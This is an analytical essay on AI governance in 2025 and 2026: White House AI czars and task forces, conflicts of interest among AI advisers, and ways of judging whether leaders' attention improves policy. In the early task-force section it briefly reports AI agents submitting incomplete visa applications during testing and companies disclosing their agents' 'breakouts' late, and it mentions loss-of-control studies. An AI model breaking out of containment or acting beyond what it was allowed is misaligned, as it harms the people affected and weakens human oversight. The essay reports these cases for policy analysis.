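The Force divided up its work at its first meeting. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of implementing the White House accord that six technology executives signed in September. Trump replaced Cairncross a few weeks later.

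The Force also asked PCAST to study risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The third could cover loss of control, which would make this the first study of that subject ordered by Trump's White House. Clayton said Sacks would lead it. Two members of PCAST, Huang and Zuckerberg, run companies that signed the accord, so the council will be judging risks that its members help to create. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

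The task force's leaders have still spoken more sternly to companies than Trump has. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they warned that week that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. They were referring to a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton says the government told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems. He also said a company could not blame an autonomous system for its actions: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

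On 12 November the Force discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents, and how to let banks, energy firms and emergency services report AI-powered attacks without fear of being sued. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* gives a good reason for such standards. OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Businesses also rely on a 2015 law that protects them when they share information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December unless Congress renewed it.

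The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the Force met its six signatories. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. In September nobody had settled who would choose the auditors, and it now seems that each company will hire its own. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors follow standards set by someone else and face penalties for a bad audit. No such standards exist yet for auditing an AI company's control over its models.

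The Justice Department has set up a matching task force, which serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It has taken over the work of the team that challenges state AI laws. Its duties include advising on bills that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell, a law firm.

The apparent absence of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies and public bodies defend their networks, could limit the new project. Geller (2026) noted this gap in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The charter does list the agency's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, among the bodies the Force will work with.

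The other gap is in testing. Biden's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has lost two directors since April, has no permanent replacement and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics worry that officials could now alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the testers might gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Britain made a similar move in July 2026, and the letter from its AISI to Burnham supports the view that testers can benefit. But AISI published that letter, while the American centre had stopped publishing before the change.

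### When does a czar coordinate?

In *Czars in the White House* (2015), the political scientists Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos argue that presidents appoint czars because the federal government is so complex that many subjects fall between departments, and because polarised parties make it hard to get anything through Congress. A czar can work across departments and start at once. This reasoning fits AI well, since commerce, defence, justice and intelligence officials all have a part in it. It also explains why an appointment can be mostly a signal, because a president under pressure can announce a czar immediately, whether or not the czar will have the means to do the job.

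The experience of earlier czars suggests that their influence depends on both the president's backing and formal powers. Richard Nixon put John Love, the governor of Colorado, in charge of energy policy in 1973. Love resigned within months, complaining that he struggled even to get the president's attention. His successor, William Simon, had Nixon's backing and an office that could decide how much fuel each part of the country received, and he soon had real influence on policy. George W. Bush made Tom Ridge his homeland security adviser after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ridge had excellent access to Bush, but he had no power over the agencies' budgets and refused to testify formally to Congress. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, partly to solve both problems, and Ridge became its first secretary.

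A post coordinates agencies when it gets them to do something they would not otherwise have done. Reed's post did this, since departments worked to his deadlines. Sacks's did it for the Action Plan, but his efforts on state laws mostly signalled what the president wanted. In two months the Force has produced a draft reporting process, some dates for the accord and a contact point in the Justice Department, which is more than a signal. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no legal authority. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. This could matter even for a voluntary accord, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might have done that. Ferguson could bring such a case as FTC chairman,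 but not as a vice chair of the Force.

### The three arrangements compared

| | Biden, 2023 to January 2025 | Trump, January 2025 to March 2026 | Trump, since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading figures | Reed, with Buchanan, Prabhakar and the National Security Council | Sacks, with Kratsios and Krishnan | Clayton, with Ferguson, Michael and Kupor |
| Access | Through the chief of staff's office | Personal, to Trump | Reports to Trump and Wiles |
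| Authority | An order with tasks and deadlines | Orders and a plan, with few deadlines | None of its own, but its leaders run agencies that have some |
| Expertise | AI and security research, engineering, policy | Investment, technology policy | Law, finance, defence technology |
| Time | Permanent staff, though Reed had other duties too | Sacks had 130 days in any 365 | 120 days, and all four leaders have other jobs |
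| Congress | Senate confirmed Prabhakar, but not Reed or Buchanan | Senate confirmed Kratsios, but not Sacks or Krishnan | Senate confirmed all four to their main jobs |

Biden's team had the most expertise, and its coordinator worked in the White House all year, unlike Sacks, and had no agency to run, unlike Clayton. The team also left the least in law, since nearly everything depended on an order that Trump could cancel with a signature. Trump's own arrangements have the same weakness, because whoever succeeds him in January 2029 could drop the accord, the plan and the Force in one day.

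Clayton's group has more usable power than Sacks had, because an agency head can open an investigation while a czar can only ask for one. But its leaders have less attention to give AI, since Clayton also has to supervise the country's spying, and Ferguson and Kupor run agencies with little connection to frontier AI. None of the four leaders has built or tested a frontier model, and the government body that tests them has no permanent head. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge makes AI safety a matter for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy is sometimes justified, for example when a test reveals how to attack a power grid, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the government is acting on what it knows.

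Clayton's group also looks the most accountable in formal terms, because congressional committees can question all four of its leaders, whereas presidents of both parties have usually kept their personal staff from testifying. But senators confirmed Clayton to run intelligence and Kupor to run federal personnel, and have never voted on what either should do about AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would protect anyone or was a public relations exercise. The report that might answer his question will go to Trump and Wiles, who can decide how much of it Congress sees.

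## Whose interests do AI advisers bring with them?

Most people who understand frontier AI learned about it by working for a company that builds it, investing in such companies, or doing research funded by people with strong views on AI. A leader looking for an expert will therefore usually find one with a stake in the policy. Choosing people from outside the field doesn't reliably avoid this. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has lobbied for Washington to override state AI laws.

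A conflict of interest is a private interest that could affect how someone does a public job. Having one isn't misconduct, and outsiders can rarely prove that it changed an adviser's advice, because the adviser might have said the same thing without it. But they can check how large the interest was and what the adviser and the government did about it.

### Shares in the industry

David Sacks agreed to become Trump's AI czar on the condition that he could keep working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he started in 2017. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) counted 708 technology investments that he held directly or through Craft, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings classified 438 of the 449 as software or hardware, although the companies advertised AI services and 41 of them had AI in their names.

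The reporters compared these holdings with his official work. In May 2025 Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. The deal alarmed some White House officials, who feared that China would get the technology. He also wanted *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, to host the July event where Trump presented the AI Action Plan, and the podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, intervened so that *All-In* would not be the only host.

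Sacks's spokeswoman called The New York Times's conflict-of-interest story false. She said he had followed the rules, none of his holdings had benefited from the Emirates deal, and *All-In* had lost money on the event. According to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'*, his lawyers told the newspaper that it had misunderstood a status Congress created to bring private-sector experts into government. They also complained that it had pursued a story about a dinner with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which they said never happened. The Times removed the reference. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that Sacks said on his podcast he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of holdings "at a substantial cost to my net worth".

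The White House had dealt with the problem in March 2025 by giving Sacks two ethics waivers. American criminal law forbids officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, and a waiver lifts that ban if the interest is too small to affect their work. The waivers described his remaining investments as "not so substantial", and the White House said he had sold, or begun to sell, over 99% of the holdings that might raise a conflict. That figure and the count of 449 could both be true if the 99% refers to value. But his public filings do not give the value of what he kept or the dates of his sales, so outsiders cannot check.

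Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the waivers were a sham, "like a presidential pardon in advance". Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, had a different objection: "My bigger problem is his judgment." An investor who believes that AI needs few rules will probably advise a president to make few rules, even if he sells his shares.

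Matt Clifford came to Downing Street from a similar business. Entrepreneur First, the investment firm he co-founded, held stakes in 449 technology companies, coincidentally the same number as Sacks's AI-linked investments. The technology department (DSIT) had refused to release the list in full, so Democracy for Sale obtained it through a freedom of information request and published it in *Revealed*. The register that DSIT published names about 40 companies in which Clifford had invested directly, including Helsing, which makes military AI, but lists Entrepreneur First as a single holding. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment fund* found that the register also omitted his role at that fund. The department replied that he had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full". That may well be right, but officials knew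 about interests that had not been disclosed to the public.

Clifford's terms were fairly strict. He could not make new investments in AI, digital skills or computing, and he had to stay out of government purchasing and any decisions to buy or sell his existing investments. He agreed to sell his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, for no more than they were worth when he signed, and has done so.

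Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, gave up more. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) records that he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera because the three AI companies' work overlapped with the institute's. He sold at the price from June 2023, when he took the job, so he gained nothing from the rise in AI companies' value while he was in office. He also arranged to make no personal gain from a fourth company, Stability AI. He still had a business connection with Clifford, as he chairs Phasecraft, a quantum computing company in which Clifford's register lists shares.

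### Employers, donors and parties

Jade Leung worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, including as its governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser*. Two years later she was advising Keir Starmer while helping to run the institute that tests OpenAI's models. Much of her value came from knowing how a frontier company makes decisions about safety. A former employee might do her old company favours, but the greater risk is that she will share its assumptions, for example that someone is bound to build the next model and the only question is how to do it safely.

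Nothing in Leung's record suggests that she was lenient with the companies. GovAI's *Jade Leung* page lists her as a co-author of a paper on regulating frontier AI, which argued that society needs to manage the risks proactively. She also helped to found GovAI, an AI governance research centre that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That foundation has long supported research on catastrophic risk, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

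Donors of this kind became controversial in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as bias, and would encourage licensing rules that suited the biggest companies. Politico also noted the foundation's links to OpenAI and Anthropic. In December, Politico reported that RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI.

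Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation, and Horizon denied that it was pursuing particular policies through its fellows. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped with the order. That winter, Politico found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia were also paying for AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

A foundation that fears a catastrophe doesn't profit from rules meant to prevent one, which is an important difference from an investor. But it can influence a government office without instructing the fellows it funds. If it mainly funds people who already worry about catastrophic risk, an understaffed office will hear about that risk more often than about other risks.

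Party ties matter in a different way, because a leader may prefer to hear from allies. Canada's government promised that its new National Council on AI would give "independent" advice. Western Standard reports that Senator Thomas Pitfield, one of the 13 members, ran the digital side of the Liberals' winning campaign in 2015 and founded a data company that has worked extensively for the party. Conservatives say that another member, Patrick Pichette, gave the maximum donation to Mark Carney's leadership campaign. The government had already chosen Pichette to lead its programme to modernise digital services. A person who helped a party win office has reasons not to say in public that its AI policy is failing. Both men may still be good advisers, and Carney would probably take bad news from Pitfield more readily than from a stranger.

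### Leaving for the companies

Officials can also acquire an interest by taking a job after they leave, and the hope of such a job may influence them while they are in government. Rishi Sunak took paid, part-time posts as a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in the autumn of 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then advised former ministers on new jobs, concluded that neither post could reasonably look like a reward for his decisions as prime minister. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic records only one meeting with the company while he was in office, the round table of May 2023. Microsoft is a much bigger supplier to the state than Anthropic. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft describes an agreement, signed after he left office, that covers about £9 billion of public spending over five years.

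ACOBA worried mainly that Sunak might seem to offer the companies unfair access to government during an intense debate over AI regulation. For two years from his last day as a minister, he was not to lobby the British government for either company, start contact with it on their behalf or advise them on bids for its contracts. His advice had to be about strategy, economics and geopolitics. A separate condition bars him indefinitely from using privileged information from his time in office. Sunak told ACOBA he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife set up.

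ACOBA's two-year conditions on Sunak ended in July 2026, the month Andy Burnham took office. They no longer stop him advising Anthropic on British policy, though Parliament's ban on paid lobbying applies to him as long as he is an MP. ACOBA closed on 12 October 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck*, days after it published Sunak's letters.

Anthropic has hired others from the same circle. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) concerns a job in the company's external affairs team for Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff. The Stack reported that Clifford announced on 2 September 2026 that he would be Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. He had left Downing Street 13 months earlier. The conditions of his adviser's post limited his role in investment decisions for ten weeks after he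 left, but did not cover a later job at an AI company.

Clifford's job at Anthropic was a problem because he still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told MPs that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company would not receive ARIA's information. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the double role a "clear conflict of interest", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). On 6 September, Clifford decided to resign, five days after the safeguards became public (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). McDonald let him stay until 6 November for the handover, on condition that ARIA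 made no partnerships with Anthropic in the meantime.

Clifford explained his move to Anthropic by saying that no single actor should make the decisions that determine AI's effects, and that Anthropic took this seriously. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy* argues that British start-ups must now compete with the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was meant to be their champion. Nobody has produced evidence that Clifford's advice in government favoured Anthropic, but the company has gained someone who knows how British ministers think about AI and whom to call.

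### Do companies exaggerate the danger or play it down?

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules, or an absence of rules, that serve it at the public's expense. People who accuse AI companies of this make two opposite arguments.

One concern is that AI companies exaggerate the danger because talk of catastrophe makes their products sound powerful and distracts from disputes over copyright or bias. It could also lead to expensive requirements, such as licences, that a large company can afford and a new one can't. The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who made the moral case for banning Sunday alcohol sales in American states and the bootleggers who profited from the bans. JD Vance's remark about a Trojan horse and the fear that donor-funded fellows would push Congress towards licensing are versions of this argument.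 In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

The other argument is that companies play down the danger because they want to build quickly without interference. On this view, investors like Sacks are the advisers to worry about. Bannon told NPR that there were ten times more regulations on opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill than on AI, and asked, "Where's the risk mitigation?"

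These arguments lead to different predictions. If companies are exaggerating the danger, they should ask for rules that burden newcomers most and oppose rules that bind only them. People with nothing to gain should also be less worried than the companies. If companies are playing down the danger, they should oppose even rules that would cost them little, and their influence should lead to exemptions and shorter delays.

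Most of the lobbying in 2025 and 2026 fits the second pattern. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for what became Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Michigan Public. More than 100 such laws existed, and most were light rules that dealt with deepfakes or required companies to be more open about how their models work. Marc Andreessen, the investment firm's co-founder, backed Sacks's case for a single national standard and called the patchwork of state rules "a startup killer". Fortune (2025) reported that the AI Action Plan also embraced many ideas from technology lobbyists and from investors who had backed Trump's campaign.

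The June 2026 order on early access to advanced models is a smaller example. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science council, called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because AI companies could comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). A review that doesn't delay new models burdens the companies very little, and it may leave the government too little time to act on what it finds.

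Anthropic is harder to fit into either pattern. It endorsed SB 53, the California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. Euronext notes that the law also protects whistleblowers and applies its reporting duties to high-revenue developers, so it spares the small rivals that a company trying to capture regulation would want to burden. But the largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, and a firm that already publishes such plans loses little when its competitors have to do the same. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who co-led a study that informed the law, has since become Anthropic's head of global affairs. The study came first, so his hiring is weak evidence against it, but the hiring will make it easier to dismiss the next expert who recommends rules that Anthropic likes.

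Both arguments can be true of one company. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has asked for international coordination, while OpenAI lobbied against the states' laws. He may sincerely fear the technology while his company resists each rule that would slow it down. A leader can't tell from a company's motives whether the danger is real, and needs the views of people whose income doesn't depend on the answer. Academics and government testers share the worry, which makes it hard to believe that the companies invented it.

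### What the rules require

British and American rules both allow an adviser to have outside interests as long as somebody manages them. The table compares the terms that applied to British advisers and former ministers with those for special government employees, Sacks's status in the White House.

| Safeguard | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Advisers declare interests to the department's most senior official, and the department decides what to publish | Special government employees need not publish their assets |
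| Recusal (stepping aside from a decision) | A condition of appointment | A criminal law, which the White House can waive |
| Divestment (selling holdings) | Negotiated case by case | Not automatic, though ethics officials may ask for it |
| Time limits | Clifford: ten weeks on investment work after leaving. Sunak: two years on lobbying | 130 days of service in any 365 |

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* sets out the American position on assets. The British system also has gaps. The Cabinet Office (2025) treats declarations by special advisers, who are ministers' political appointees, about their own interests as confidential. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) states that personal shareholdings "have been disclosed but not published". In January 2026 the register still listed Clifford as the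 prime minister's adviser, more than five months after he had left.

Recusal works well for contracts but badly for general policy, which affects hundreds of companies at once. An adviser with shares in Faculty can leave the room when officials discuss hiring Faculty, but an AI adviser who stepped aside from everything that affects AI companies would have no work left. Clifford argued that AI companies should be able to train their systems on copyrighted material, and Kobie, in *Who is Matt Clifford?*, quotes the film director Beeban Kidron's complaint about listening only "to those who stand to benefit from a policy". The first waiver for Sacks allowed him to work despite such a conflict. According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, it covered matters "of general applicability" to the whole digital asset industry. Trump had dismissed the director of the Office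 of Government Ethics a month earlier.

Divestment on Hogarth's terms is the most effective remedy for conflicts of interest created by shares, because it removes both the holding and any profit from the period in office. It will also deter some people, since few investors would give up years of growth for an unpaid or modestly paid job. It does not address conflicts involving a future employer.

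The American 130-day limit is meant to keep part-time officials temporary, but it is easy to stretch. In a letter to Sacks, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other Democratic and independent lawmakers (2025) calculated that someone working every business day since the inauguration would have reached 130 days on 25 July 2025. The White House counted only the days he worked as czar, and he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley. Ethics guidance counts any day with more than trivial work, which could include answering a few emails in California. The limit doesn't restrict what advisers own, and it may even strengthen their ties to business, because they have to earn a living on the days they aren't serving.

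Leaders depend less on any one person's interests when they hear from several advisers whose interests differ. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of business influence in government, counts 12 industry executives or investors with significant stakes in AI among the 13 members of the president's science council. These 12 compete with each other, and Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg may disagree about chip prices, but nearly all of them lose if new rules slow AI down. A smaller group with an investor, a union official and a safety researcher would disagree about more of the important questions.

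Technical staff on the government's payroll are the best protection, since they can check what companies and advisers tell a leader. This protection is incomplete because AISI recruits from the companies it tests, as it did with Leung, and its staff may hope to go back. A government could bar testers from joining those companies for a year or two after they leave, much as ACOBA barred Sunak from lobbying, but fewer people would then apply for jobs that are already hard to fill.

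## How can one tell whether a leader's engagement improves policy?

A leader can spend months on AI without improving any policy, and an adviser who owns no shares in AI companies can still be wrong. To judge whether the leader's engagement helped, we need to know what counts as a better policy and what would have happened if the leader had ignored AI.

### What to check

"Good policy" is too vague to test, but outsiders can check its parts one at a time. Suppose a prime minister takes up AI risk and passes a law that makes companies test frontier models before release. There are six things to look at:

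- Accurate premises: can tests find the abilities that ministers fear, and did anyone tell ministers how often tests miss them?
- Timeliness: does the law take effect before the dangerous models come out?
- Delivery: has the government hired enough testers, and do companies hand over their models?
- Durability: does the testing continue under the next prime minister?
- Results: do companies fix what the testers find, and does less harm follow?
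- Cost: how much money and delay does the law cause, and what else could those officials have done?

A policy can do well on some measures and badly on others. For example, a summit can be well timed but have no lasting effect, and a carefully drafted law can come too late. Within a year or two, journalists and parliamentary committees can check whether a policy has been carried out, but its results take much longer to appear and can be misleading even then.

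Results can be misleading, as the Covid-19 pandemic shows. The Omicron variant reached the UK in late 2021, after its four governments had relaxed most restrictions. More than 30,000 people died with Covid over the following months, but the health service avoided the disaster many had feared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the governments had taken a risk, and that the consequences would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well or Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. Similarly, a leader who takes no precautions against AI risk and sees no catastrophe may have judged the danger correctly or may have been lucky.

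### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing countries whose leaders did and did not engage with AI risk can be misleading, because leaders usually take up a problem once it is already pressing, as Andy Burnham did after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. If AI-assisted attacks keep rising in Britain, his engagement will look useless, even if it prevented many others.

The comparison can also make a leader's engagement look more useful than it was. A government with able officials and a good testing institute can brief its leader well, but it would probably handle AI fairly well even if the leader took little interest. The two errors work in opposite directions, and there is no easy way to tell which is larger.

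Economists face the same problem when they study whether leaders affect growth. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession, and that coups are less likely when growth is good. Long-serving leaders will therefore tend to have good growth figures, whether or not they caused the growth.

Researchers need to know what would have happened without the leader's engagement. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, but researchers can estimate it when chance determines either who receives some information or when a leader leaves office.

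### Mayors and tax letters

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment that randomly assigned who received information. They worked with Brazil's national association of municipalities, whose 2016 convention brought together mayors about to start new terms. Brazilian mayors are a useful stand-in for heads of government because voters elect them directly and they have a lot of personal power over local policy.

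The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the experiment and invited them to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters, leaving the other 937 as a control group. A Brazilian instructor explained what the letters should say and presented studies showing that they get more people to pay on time. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they used such letters.

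About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities used reminders. A mayor's attendance raised the municipality's chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points.

To see what this means, imagine that 1,000 mayors receive an invitation:

1. About 379 of them attend.
2. Without any session, about 317 of the 1,000 municipalities would use reminder letters.
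3. The session adds 10.3 points among those who attend, and 10.3% of 379 is about 39.
4. About 356 municipalities therefore end up using the letters, instead of 317.

So the session changes policy for about one in ten mayors who attend and one in 26 who are invited. The estimate for attending has a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have shifted it) of 5.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. In the imaginary group, that is between zero and nearly 80 extra municipalities.

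The random invitations mattered because mayors with university degrees were 15 percentage points more likely to attend than those without. If Hjort and colleagues had compared the mayors who came with those who stayed away, they might have credited the session with things that better-educated mayors would have done anyway.

This is much stronger evidence than the clicks that the Schiffs counted among American state legislators, because it shows governments doing something different more than a year later. But it covers only part of the list above, because the researchers could measure whether a municipality sent letters but not whether it collected more tax as a result. They chose letters partly because letters were cheap, easy to send and unlikely to cause a political row. They also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked equally well.

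A separate experiment with 764 officials, most of them mayors, tested how they responded to research on programmes for young children. They were willing to give up part of their experimental budget to see the results. On average they revised their views after seeing them, though about a quarter did not change their views at all. They also gave too little weight to the size of a study. One study had almost 11 times as many participants as another, but by the researchers' calculation the officials gave it less than twice the weight. Unlike the policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's workshops, they did not take good news more seriously than bad.

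These results are encouraging for anyone who briefs leaders, but the mayors learned about a remedy that researchers had already tested several times, while a leader briefed on AI risk mostly learns about a danger. There are no comparable trials of incident reporting or compulsory testing. The mayors could also adopt their policy, sending a letter, without needing much from anyone else. That is closer to asking a company for early access to a model than to passing a law that the company will fight.

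### Leaders who died in office

A leader's death from illness or an accident is also a natural experiment, because its timing has little to do with how the economy is doing. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examines 57 such deaths of national leaders since 1945, in countries with usable economic data. It excludes assassinations, which can have political causes. For each death, it compares average growth in the years before and after, then checks whether the change was larger than that country's normal ups and downs.

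The changes were larger than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five out of six leaders, adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years, a country growing at 3.5% a year would be about 16% richer than if it had grown at 2%.

Jones and Olken found that leaders' deaths affected growth in autocracies, most of all where no party or legislature could restrain the leader, but not in democracies. The most likely reason is that parliaments, courts and parties limit what one person can do. But the test also can't detect a leader's influence if the successor is very similar, as a deputy from the same party might be.

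*Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) extended this method to more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, using changes of leader that followed a natural death or terminal illness. It confirmed that leaders matter for growth, and found that growth was higher under more educated ones. This evidence is a little more relevant to a leader's ability to use advice. But although the timing of a leader's death is random, the choice of successor is not, and educated leaders may differ from others in their wealth, connections or choice of advisers.

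These studies show that it can matter who leads a country, which some historians would dispute. They don't show that it matters how much time a leader spends on a particular subject, and they reveal little about any one leader. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Economists usually can't tell whether a particular leader was good for growth, even with decades of figures, so a confident verdict on one leader's AI policy after six months is probably wrong or at least premature.

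Burnham's and Donald Trump's personal views may still matter despite the result for democracies, because economic growth depends on millions of people, while some AI policies need only one person's approval. Jones and Olken found clear changes in monetary policy when leaders died, but only ambiguous ones in trade and in taxes and spending. Leaders probably matter most for decisions they can make alone, which in AI include executive orders, appointments and summits.

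### Scientific advice during Covid-19

The UK's response to Covid-19 in 2020 suggests that leaders' attention and expert advice are not enough to produce good policy. Few democratic leaders have engaged with a technical subject as intensely as the UK's did that year, and eminent scientists advised them. The country's four governments faced the same virus at the same time, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry summed up their response as "too little, too late".

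The Inquiry endorsed modelling which suggests that locking down England a week earlier, in March 2020, would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions. Such models usually assume that people's behaviour stays the same unless the government steps in, but many people change their behaviour when they are frightened. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but we can be much more confident that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths, because infections were growing very fast and even a week made a large difference.

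Heather Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, praised the advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), but found that ministers had not made their aims clear to the scientists. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist, said that he and his fellow modellers were slow to study lockdowns in early March because they weren't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Meanwhile, ministers were waiting for advice. Government departments also sent the scientists many requests, some too vague to answer and others with almost impossible deadlines.

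SAGE's minutes left out some useful information because they gave one agreed view and omitted dissent. One participant thought this gave policymakers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice. He thought that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask the two senior advisers whom to believe, and end up relying on one person. Hallett mostly agreed with him, since reaching agreement took at most two days. But she wanted future minutes to say how confident the group was, and wanted scientists to give ministers a range of options, which is close to what Pielke means by an honest broker.

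Ministers often didn't understand what the scientists told them. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his private notes that Prime Minister Boris Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times" and found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to grasp. Vallance did not think Johnson was the only one. Ministers also confused forecasts, which estimate what will happen, with scenarios, which estimate what would happen under certain conditions. In autumn 2020 they used worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. When things turned out less badly, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers as if the scenarios had been forecasts.

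AISI reported a doubling time for hacking tasks, but its warning that AI could outpace human control "if nothing changes" is a scenario. If companies and governments do change something and nothing terrible happens, critics may well call the warning a failed prediction. An adviser can prepare for this by explaining the difference before the leader quotes the warning in public.

Comparing the four governments also gives some rough evidence. In autumn 2020 Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown, while England's weaker restrictions let the virus keep spreading. But good process did not ensure prompt action in Wales, where the whole Cabinet took part in decisions, mostly by consensus. Scientists advised on 5 October that Wales needed further restrictions, but its government waited until 23 October to impose a two-week "firebreak". The comparison is only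 suggestive, because the governments differed in population and powers as well as in how they used advice.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

The vaccine programme went much better, and governments have been copying it since. When Burnham launched his AI Taskforce in July 2026, the UK government cited the Vaccine Taskforce as proof that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can achieve extraordinary things. The government also credited Vallance with leading the Vaccine Taskforce, although Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist with long experience of biotechnology, chaired it during the critical months. She took the job in May 2020 at Johnson's request.

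Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020, before any other European country, and gave about 132 million doses in 2021. Hallett, in *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, cites an estimate that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. Without the taskforce, Britain would probably have got vaccines later, as other countries did, so the taskforce's contribution is only the lives saved by getting them earlier. Hallett also credits decades of earlier research, Britain's clinical trial system and a flexible medicines regulator.

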